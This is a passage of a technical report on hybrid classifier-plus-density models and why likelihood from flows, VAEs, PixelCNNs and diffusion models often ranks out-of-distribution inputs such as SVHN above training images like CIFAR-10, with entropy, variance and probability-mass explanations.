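# Hybrid generative-discriminative models and the failure of likelihood as an outlier score

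## Background: classifiers, density models and the idea of rejecting unlikely inputs

A hybrid generative-discriminative model combines a classifier with a model of the classifier's inputs. The classifier gives p(y|x), the probability of each class y given an input x. The input model gives p(x), a probability density over inputs, which provides a measure of how ordinary an input looks compared with the training data. Researchers have used hybrid models for several purposes, including learning from partly labelled data. This report focuses on their use in detecting outliers, which are inputs drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. Most papers call these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

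A plain classifier cannot reject an input. If a network trained to classify animals and vehicles is given a photograph of a house number, it still outputs probabilities for cat, truck and the other classes that sum to one. A density model used alongside the classifier might flag the photograph as unlikely before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

### Confidence far from the training data

The usual neural classifier computes a score f_k(x), called a logit, for each class k, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

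p(y = k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a long-standing safeguard called the reject option, which passes a case to a human expert if the confidence falls below a threshold. This works where classes overlap, such as when a scan could show either a tumour or healthy tissue. It does little about outliers, as a one-dimensional example shows.

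Suppose the input is a single number. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, class B has mean −1 and the same standard deviation, and both are equally common. Bayes' theorem gives p(A|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), the same form a one-layer network would learn. The probability of A is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1, the centre of class A, and 0.998 at x = 3. At x = 10, nine standard deviations past the nearest class centre, it is within about two parts in a billion of 1, even though no training example is anywhere near. An input of 10 would almost certainly come from A if it had to come from one of the two classes, but it may come from neither.

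Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep networks also behave this way when they are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t), and the usual convolution and pooling layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each. As an input x is scaled up to αx, it can cross only finitely many regions, so beyond some α it stays in a single region. There each logit is a straight line in α, and the gap between the logit with the steepest slope and the others grows without limit. The softmax confidence therefore tends to 1.

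The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Dividing the logits by a constant "temperature" is a common fix for overconfidence, but the network still reaches the same confidence further out.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). When they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, every ordinarily trained network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

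Overconfidence is milder on real photographs of the wrong kind. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers (the SVHN set) and 0.95 on its own test images, so confidence carries some information about outliers. Overconfidence also depends on the type of classifier. Hein and colleagues also showed that in radial basis function networks, whose scores decay with distance from the training points, confidence far from the data falls to 1/K for K classes.

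### Rejecting inputs of low density

Christopher Bishop's remedy, proposed in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), was to fit a density p(x) to the training inputs and distrust the network wherever the density falls below a chosen threshold. He tried it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. In the example above, the density of the two classes together is about 0.23 at x = 1 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 10, so almost any threshold separates the two points.

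Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, write the rule for a hybrid model as follows, with τ for the threshold:

- if p(x) ≥ τ, output p(y|x);
- if p(x) < τ, output p(y).

Here p(y) is the frequency of each class, which one can estimate from its share of the training set. With ten equally common classes, a rejected input gets a probability of 10% for each class, the same prediction one would make without seeing the input. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest setting τ to the lowest density of any training example, minus some slack. Another choice, which *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) attributes to Bishop's approach, is to set τ so that the accepted region holds a fixed share of the probability mass, such as 95%. At 95%, one ordinary input in twenty is wrongly rejected.

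At about the same time as Bishop, Padhraic Smyth of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a hybrid to monitor the pointing system of a 34-metre antenna that tracks spacecraft. Smyth reports in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that a neural network separated normal operation from three known faults, while a density model added a fifth state, "unknown". During one test the hybrid assigned a stretch of about two minutes to the unknown state, and Smyth then found large, unexplained transients in the sensor record for that period. Without the density model, the system had labelled the same stretch as one of the known faults. A density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the hybrid but was significantly worse at telling the known states apart, which supports keeping both parts.

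Smyth's version also offers a way to set the threshold. If outliers make up a share ε of all inputs and have density u(x), then by Bayes' theorem an input is more likely an outlier than not when (1 − ε) p(x) < ε u(x). If u is constant, this is Bishop's rule with τ = εu/(1 − ε). In the two-class example, suppose that one input in a hundred is an outlier and that outliers are spread evenly between −20 and 20, so that u = 0.025. Then τ is about 0.00025, and the rule rejects everything beyond roughly ±4.65, where the classifier's confidence has already reached 99.99%.

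The assumption that outliers have a constant density u is important. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistical testing, implies that the best way to tell two distributions apart is to use the ratio of their densities. When outliers are uniform, this ratio depends on p(x) alone, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking inputs by density is then optimal. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on detecting outliers with density ratios, describes the same assumption as the weak point of most existing detectors. Real outliers may not be uniform, and if they are concentrated where p(x) is high, even a perfect fit to the training data will not help. Smyth had already called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

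### Density, entropy and divergence

Density and probability are different but often confused. A number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 everywhere in that interval. The probability that it lands between 0.02 and 0.03 is density times width, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the probability of any single value is zero. In the literature on outliers, "likelihood" usually means a density for images and a probability for text, because text consists of discrete tokens.

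Pixel values in stored images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous model could reach an unlimited density by placing ever narrower spikes on those values. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) follow the common practice of adding a little random noise to the pixels during training, which brings the density closer to a probability.

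The entropy of a distribution p is its average negative log-density under itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since its results are easier to predict. For densities the figure can drop below zero: the number drawn from between 0 and 0.1 has an entropy of −3.3 bits.

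The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the model matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. If the biased coin is the truth and the model is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping their roles gives 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the usual sense.

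Training reduces the model's average negative log-likelihood on data from p, which equals the entropy plus the divergence, H(p) + KL(p‖q). For the biased coin and the fair model, this is 0.47 + 0.53 = 1 bit. Training cannot change H(p), so raising the average log-likelihood of the data is the same as lowering the divergence. But the average is taken only over the training distribution, so the objective does not directly penalise a high density at inputs that p never produces. The only constraint on the density there is that q must integrate to 1 over the whole space.

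### The main kinds of density model

**Gaussian mixtures** are the oldest kind still in use. The density is a weighted sum of normal distributions, each with its own mean and covariance:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

where the weights π_k sum to 1. The two-class example is a mixture with two components of weight 0.5. The density is exact and cheap, but generative models of this sort tend to scale badly with the number of input values. Smyth gave the mixture only two of the twelve sensor features for that reason. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, grew a mixture to describe the normal states of a medical signal and used it to detect epileptic seizures.

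**Autoregressive models** split the input into an ordered list of D values and predict each from those before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

This is the chain rule of probability, so the result is again exact. If a model gives three successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the phrase has probability 0.01. PixelCNN applies the scheme to images, pixel by pixel, and most language models apply it to text.

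**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) assume that each input arises from a hidden code z. A decoder network gives p(x|z), and the true density would be an average over all possible codes, which nobody can compute for a large network. An encoder network q(z|x) therefore proposes plausible codes for each input, and the model reports a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

The expectation on the right is high when the proposed codes reproduce the input well. The divergence term penalizes codes that are far from the prior p(z), commonly a standard normal distribution. A low value of the bound can therefore mean either that the input has low density or that the bound is loose. Models that compute the density exactly avoid this ambiguity.

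**Normalizing flows** pass the input through an invertible network f to a vector z of the same size, and give z a simple density such as a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then yields an exact density for x:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain its role through conservation of probability mass. A small region of inputs must have the same mass as its image under f, so the density at x is higher where f stretches space. For example, if f(x) = 2x in one dimension and the base density is standard normal, the density at 0 is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

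For a general network with thousands of inputs, the determinant would cost far too much. Many flows get round this with the affine coupling layer, which cuts the vector into halves a and b and outputs

a′ = exp(s(b)) ⊙ a + t(b),  b′ = b

where s and t are ordinary neural networks and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Since b passes through unchanged, one can recompute s(b) and t(b) and solve for a, so the layer is invertible even though s and t are not. Its log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of s(b). Later layers reshuffle the vector so that every entry gets its turn. Glow, the flow in many of the experiments on outliers, stacks layers of this type.

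**Energy-based models** drop the requirement that the density integrate to 1. A network assigns each input a number E(x), the energy, and

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs. As Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, point out, almost any network can serve as E, but Z is normally out of reach. What one gets is an unnormalised value. For ranking inputs that is enough, because Z is the same for all of them. Training is harder. The standard method needs samples from the model itself, which come from long chains of small random steps, and Song and Kingma note that cutting the chains short biases the result. A classifier's logits can also define an energy, which is how joint energy-based models work. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data in many small steps, are a more recent kind of generative model and usually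 supply a bound on the likelihood.

### Scores and standard image sets

Papers on images usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative log₂-likelihood divided by the number of input values. A lower score means a more likely image. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a model that treated all 256 levels of each value as equally likely would score 8. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.46 on that set's test images, or about 10,600 bits per image. Dividing by the number of values makes large differences look small. If two such images differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, they differ by 307 bits in total, so the model assigns one about 10⁹² times the density of the other.

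To judge a detector, researchers mix in-distribution test inputs with outliers and compute the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose two in-distribution inputs score 1 and 3, and two outliers score 2 and 4. The outlier scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score outliers as less anomalous than in-distribution inputs.

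AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can hide poor performance at the threshold a user chooses. With plain confidence as the score, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 against images of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Six image sets recur in these experiments.

| Set | What the images show | Usual format |
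|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, plants, animals and scenes in 100 classes | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32, colour |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Colour, cropped and shrunk to fit the model |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey |
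| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey |

Researchers typically test outlier detection by training a density model on one dataset and taking outliers from another of the same format, for instance SVHN for CIFAR-10 or MNIST for FashionMNIST. People can easily tell CIFAR-10's horses from SVHN's house numbers, so one would expect Bishop's rule to give an AUROC close to 1. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows, VAEs and PixelCNNs trained on CIFAR-10 all assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

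## How often density models rate outliers as more likely than training data

### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They measured the likelihood of each model's training images, test images from the same dataset, and test images from a different dataset. Their version of Glow was small enough for one GPU but fitted CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the original, which scored 3.35 bits per dimension. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

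| Glow trained on | Own training images | Own test images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The average log-likelihood of house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 values, that comes to about 3,300 bits per image, so the density at an average house number is roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density at an average CIFAR-10 photograph. CIFAR-10's own training and test images differ by only 240 bits. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, with 784 values per image, the gap is 882 bits. Histograms show the outliers' scores shifted as a group, so a few extreme images do not explain these averages.

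The CIFAR-10 model still fit SVHN worse than a Glow trained on SVHN, which scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, about 1,000 bits per image better. The inversion also occurred in only one direction for each pair of datasets. When Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the two sets, the model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and a model trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST.

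Other models and training sets gave similar results. PixelCNNs and VAEs also gave the outliers higher likelihood on both pairs of datasets, and RealNVP, an older flow, behaved like Glow. A Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to house numbers than to CelebA's celebrity faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The margin was wide for SVHN and modest for the other two.

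The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihood to an image with every pixel set to the same mid-grey, at 0.589 bits per dimension. House numbers came second and its own training data third. The model did give random noise a low likelihood, at 15.773 bits per dimension, almost twice the 8 bits that uniform guessing would give.

Nalisnick and colleagues also examined two simple remedies. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the SVHN and CIFAR-10 curves never crossed during training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows trained from different starting points left the gap almost unchanged.

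### Latent density and volume

Nalisnick and colleagues separately plotted the latent log-density and the log-determinant (the volume term), which add up to the flow's log-likelihood, for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the latent term, as they should, but so much higher on the volume term that their total log-likelihood was higher.

This made the volume term seem the most likely cause. Training rewards a large determinant, which tends to make the network sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas many older regularisation methods penalise that sensitivity.

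They tested the suspicion by building a Glow whose volume term is the same for every input. Only the scaling factor exp(s(b)) changes volume in an affine coupling layer, so they removed it and kept the shift t(b), which gives the layer a determinant of 1. Glow also has layers that mix the colour channels, but their determinant depends only on the learned weights. The volume term therefore adds the same constant to every image's score and cannot affect the ranking.

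The SVHN house numbers still received higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. In a constant-volume flow with a standard normal base density, this can happen only if the house numbers' latent vectors lie closer to the origin than those of the training images. The inversion therefore comes from the volume term in an ordinary Glow, but from the latent term once the volume term is removed. Nalisnick and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data instead, and pointed out that SVHN's pixels have about the same means as CIFAR-10's but smaller variances.

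### Which outliers cause it

Other groups found the problem at about the same time. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reports the inversion for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, as did an earlier version of the paper by Choi and Jang. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found PixelCNN++ unreliable as an outlier detector and retrained it with examples of outliers.

Choi and colleagues tested more kinds of outlier. With plain likelihood as the score, their Glow model reached an AUROC of only 0.075 on SVHN, but 0.756 on CelebA, 0.938 on shrunken ImageNet photographs, and 1 on random noise. Reversing the score would raise the SVHN result to 0.925 but lower the ImageNet result to 0.062 and the noise result to 0, so one would have to know in advance which kind of outlier to expect.

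Likelihood also failed to detect some changes that people notice at once. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down was 0.506, about the same as guessing.

Two more recent papers from Yonsei University let us compare flows. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) includes results for Glow on images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses a residual flow, a later design that makes a residual network invertible by limiting how strongly each layer can stretch its input. The entries are AUROCs with plain likelihood as the score.

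| Trained on | Outliers | Glow, Kim and colleagues | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.509 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.582 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.985 | 0.999 |

Every severe inversion in the table has SVHN as the outlier set. For the pairs without SVHN, detection ranges from chance to mediocre, which is poor but not inverted. Much of the literature's evidence for extreme inversion comes from this one collection of smooth, low-contrast images.

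Results vary more for the other well-known pair, FashionMNIST and MNIST. A VAE that Choi and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.423 on MNIST, a mild inversion, but Kim and Yoon's residual flow scored 0.880. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the grey images to 32 × 32 and copied them into three colour channels, so the improvement may come from the preprocessing rather than the model.

Kim and Yoon also show that a small amount of noise can undo an inversion. They added random noise to the house numbers and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels, the AUROC was close to 1. The digits were as legible as before, so the ranking depended on fine pixel detail rather than on what the picture shows.

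### Newer and larger models

The residual flow fits images better than the first flows, but its inversions on SVHN are if anything worse than Glow's. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The models that gave higher likelihood to CelebA images were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.

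Flows for larger and more varied images have the same weakness. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that one of them, DenseFlow, gives very high likelihood to sketches, artistic renditions and the near-miss photographs in the ImageNet-O dataset, all of which are poorly represented in the training data.

Diffusion models have since overtaken flows at generating images. Converting a trained diffusion model into a continuous flow gives a quite accurate estimate of the likelihood, rather than only a bound. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, did this with a model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it again rated SVHN as more likely than CIFAR-10. When they fitted the same kind of model to features from a classifier, it correctly rated CIFAR-10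 as more likely. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a larger and more recent design, using its training loss as the outlier score, and it also failed to detect outliers.

Diffusion models also assign high likelihood to blank images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered sampling towards regions of high density. Depending on the noise level at which the steering began, they obtained blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred photographs. All had much higher likelihood than the images such models normally generate, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph also raised its likelihood. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, estimated from the size of its compressed PNG file.

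This evidence is not a systematic survey of current image models, and much of it reuses the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair. Still, the problem persists on pixels after eight years of improvements in density models.

### Tabular data

Many practical uses of outlier detection involve tables of measurements, such as card payments or medical records, and results differ on this kind of data. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on ordinary credit card transactions. It separated 492 frauds from 492 ordinary transactions with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained with examples of fraud.

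The broadest test is the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues. They used all 47 tabular datasets in the public benchmark ADBench to avoid picking favourable ones. They compared the plain likelihood of NICE, an early constant-volume flow, with 13 other anomaly detectors, six classical and seven based on deep learning. Each method trained on half of the normal data, then scored the other half together with all the anomalies. They repeated this ten times per dataset.

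The flow had the highest mean AUROC of the 14 methods, 0.858, and the next best had 0.836. It ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it scored 0.465. Yeast seems to be hard for all the methods, since eight of the other 13 also scored below 0.5 and the best of the 13 reached only 0.632. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average score on these same datasets, which probably raises all the scores a little, but hardly enough to hide an AUROC as low as the 0.03 seen on images.

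They also propose a formal test for what they call the counterintuitive phenomenon. A dataset shows it only if most rival detectors outperform the flow and the smallest of their winning margins exceeds a set threshold. No tabular dataset met both conditions. The test is very lenient towards the flow, since one narrow win by a rival is enough for a dataset to fail the second condition. The number of AUROCs below 0.5 is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

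Kim and colleagues suggest that tabular data is less prone to this failure partly because it has fewer dimensions. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each feature makes outliers slightly more likely than normal data on average, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of features. For independent features, the random spread in the total grows only with the square root of that number.

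Suppose the outlier's average advantage in log-likelihood is 0.1 bits per feature, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. Over 20 features, its total advantage averages 2 bits with a standard deviation of 4.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.33. Over 3,072 features, the average is 307 bits with a standard deviation of 55, and the AUROC is practically zero.

On this account, higher dimension magnifies an existing inversion rather than creating one, and it magnifies a correct ranking in the same way. Kim and colleagues tested the idea by reducing images to a smaller number of statistically independent components before training a RealNVP. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and from 0.12 to 0.47 for CelebA against SVHN. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.85.

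But all three inverted pairs still had an AUROC below 0.5 at 30 components, which is an ordinary number of features for a table. The widest dataset in the benchmark, with 1,555 features describing internet advertisements, gave an AUROC of 0.87. Low dimension can make an inversion milder, but it does not explain why inversions are so rare in tables.

The other part of their explanation is that features in a table depend on one another less than neighbouring pixels do. They estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. For CIFAR-10 it was 11, or 0.4% of the number of pixel values, and none of the four image sets they examined exceeded 2%. For the four tabular sets they list, it ranged from 39% to 81% of the number of features. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not vary the dependence between features while holding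 everything else fixed. They also left out raw genomic data, which has tens of thousands of strongly related features. Their finding that inversion is rare does not extend to such data, which resemble images more than any other tabular data do.

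## Why even an exact density can rank outliers first

A likelihood inversion can occur even when the density is exact, not only when the model is badly fitted. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) compared the likelihoods of images generated by flows and diffusion models with the likelihoods of outliers. Numerical error aside, a model's density is exact for its own samples. Yet for almost every pair of datasets, the generated images had lower likelihood than the outliers.

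The generated images also scored below the real training images, so the models had not matched their training data perfectly. But that mismatch cannot explain why outliers score higher than a model's own samples. Entropy, variance, the difference between density and probability, and the choice of coordinates each partly explain this.

### Entropy

For outliers as for training data, the average negative log-likelihood is entropy plus divergence from the model. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the distribution of the outliers and p for the model's density. Then

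E_P[log p] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p)

E_Q[log p] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

and subtracting one from the other gives

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Bishop's rule requires the left side to be positive. KL(Q‖p) helps because it is large when the model fits the outliers badly. But H(Q) − H(P) is negative when the outliers are simpler than the training data, and it can outweigh the other terms. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, proposed this as the reason images of house numbers get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs.

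Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the outlier distribution Q has the same mean but variance 0.01, and the model is exact, so p = P. Then KL(Q‖p) is 1.808 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits), KL(P‖p) is zero, and H(Q) − H(P) is −2.303 nats. The total is −0.495 nats, so the average log-density of outliers is about half a nat per dimension higher than that of samples from P. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 1,521 nats.

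Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood even if most of them score lower than in-distribution inputs. To bound how often an individual outlier scores higher, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. If the average gap is m and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to s², a random outlier has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution input with probability at least 1 − s²/m². For this example, the bound is uninformative in one dimension, although the outlier scores higher 94% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, the lower bound is 99.93%.

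If we instead train the model on the narrow distribution and draw outliers from the wide one, the training data have a higher average log-likelihood, by 49.5 nats per dimension. Exact models cannot produce an inversion in both directions, because the two gaps in average log-likelihood (training data minus outliers) sum to KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q), which is positive. This fits the one-way inversions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and between FashionMNIST and MNIST.

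Low-entropy outliers score higher than the training data only if they also lie close enough to where the density is high. If we move the narrow distribution's mean from 0 to 2, its entropy stays the same, but the exact model now scores it 1.5 nats per dimension below the training data.

Nobody knows the entropies of real image distributions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue qualitatively that CIFAR-10 is far more complex than SVHN, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The scores that Nalisnick and colleagues published give some bounds. Their Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN, so SVHN's entropy is at most that. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 2.389 on the same images, so KL(Q‖p) is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, which pushes the ranking in the right direction by lowering SVHN's average log-likelihood under that model.

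The penalty for the CIFAR-10 model's misfit to SVHN is smaller than the gap between the model's score on CIFAR-10 and the entropy of SVHN. The model scored 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, which is at least 1.41 more than the entropy of SVHN. We cannot determine from these figures how much of that excess comes from the entropy of CIFAR-10 and how much comes from the model's misfit to CIFAR-10.

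The noise experiment by Kim and Yoon is better evidence. They intended it as a test of the entropy account, since noise raises the entropy of the house numbers. They also proved that with Gaussian noise of variance σ² on d-dimensional outliers, the average gap in favour of the training data is at least

(d/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p)

The bound, which grows with σ², also suggests why the inversion vanished at a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.56 brightness levels. Gaussian noise of that size has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension. An image with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise, so no model could give the noisy digits an average score below 3.40. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow scored 3.46 on CIFAR-10, so slightly more noise makes an inversion of the averages impossible for such a model.

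The entropy account has a problem if outliers lie where the training distribution has no density, because KL(Q‖p) is then infinite for an exact model and the outliers rank last however simple they are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that trained models do not behave this way, which suggests that poor fit is partly responsible. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, are more sceptical, because even the slightest Gaussian noise gives a distribution some density everywhere. But with noise that slight, KL(Q‖p) could be finite and still enormous, in which case an exact model would still rank the SVHN images last.

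### Variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had already offered a narrower explanation, based on the means and variances of the pixels. They approximated log p near a point x₀ by its value there, its slope and its curvature. Averaging that approximation over each distribution and subtracting leaves one term for the difference in means and one for the difference in variances. If both distributions have mean x₀, the first term vanishes and

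E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[C(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

Here C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. At a peak of the density, C is negative, so outliers with smaller variance get higher likelihood. For the two normal distributions above, C is −1 and the formula gives ½ × 0.99 = 0.495, as before. The approximation is exact in this case because the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic.

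To apply the formula to images, they used the constant-volume Glow, whose volume term adds nothing to C. C is therefore just the curvature of the Gaussian on the latent vectors, scaled by the layers that mix the colour channels. The table gives the variance of each channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
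|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

With a standard normal latent density, the predicted advantage of SVHN is

½(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where each α depends on the learned mixing weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever values training gives to the weights. The sign also stays the same for any other log-concave latent density, such as a Laplace or logistic one. This would explain why neither early stopping nor averaging several models helped.

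Two further observations agree with this explanation. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets and SVHN the lowest, and a Glow model trained on ImageNet gave SVHN the highest likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

The derivation makes strong assumptions, and its authors call the approximation crude. It assumes that the two datasets have equal means, which is only roughly true, since the average value at a given pixel position differs between them by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels. The expansion is accurate only near the mean image, and real photographs lie far from it. The derivation also drops the curvature that the flow's shift networks contribute, and it treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, as if neighbouring pixels were uncorrelated.

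The last assumption probably matters most. A model that treats all 3,072 values as independent Gaussians with CIFAR-10's average channel variances would favour SVHN by about 385 bits per image if the means were equal. The gap for the ordinary Glow was about 3,300 bits. The spread of individual pixel values can therefore produce an inversion, but much of the observed gap presumably comes from how smoothly neighbouring pixels vary in SVHN.

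More recent work supports the link between density and contrast without assuming a constant-volume flow. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained an energy-based model on ImageNet photographs and then altered the brightness and contrast of some images. Changing the brightness hardly affected the density the model assigned, while raising the contrast lowered it.

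### Density and probability mass

In many dimensions, regions differ so much in volume that the densest one may hold almost no probability. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, where the log-density is about −2,823 nats. At any other point x, the log-density is lower by half the squared length of x. The squared length of a random sample is a sum of 3,072 terms that each average 1, so a sample's log-density is on average 1,536 nats below the log-density at the origin, with a standard deviation of about 39 nats.

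Samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie in a thin shell about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. Almost none fall near the centre, because the volume at radius r grows like r³⁰⁷¹. The chance of drawing a point less than half as far out as the shell is below 1 in 10⁴²⁴, although every such point has a log-density at least 1,152 nats above that of a typical sample.

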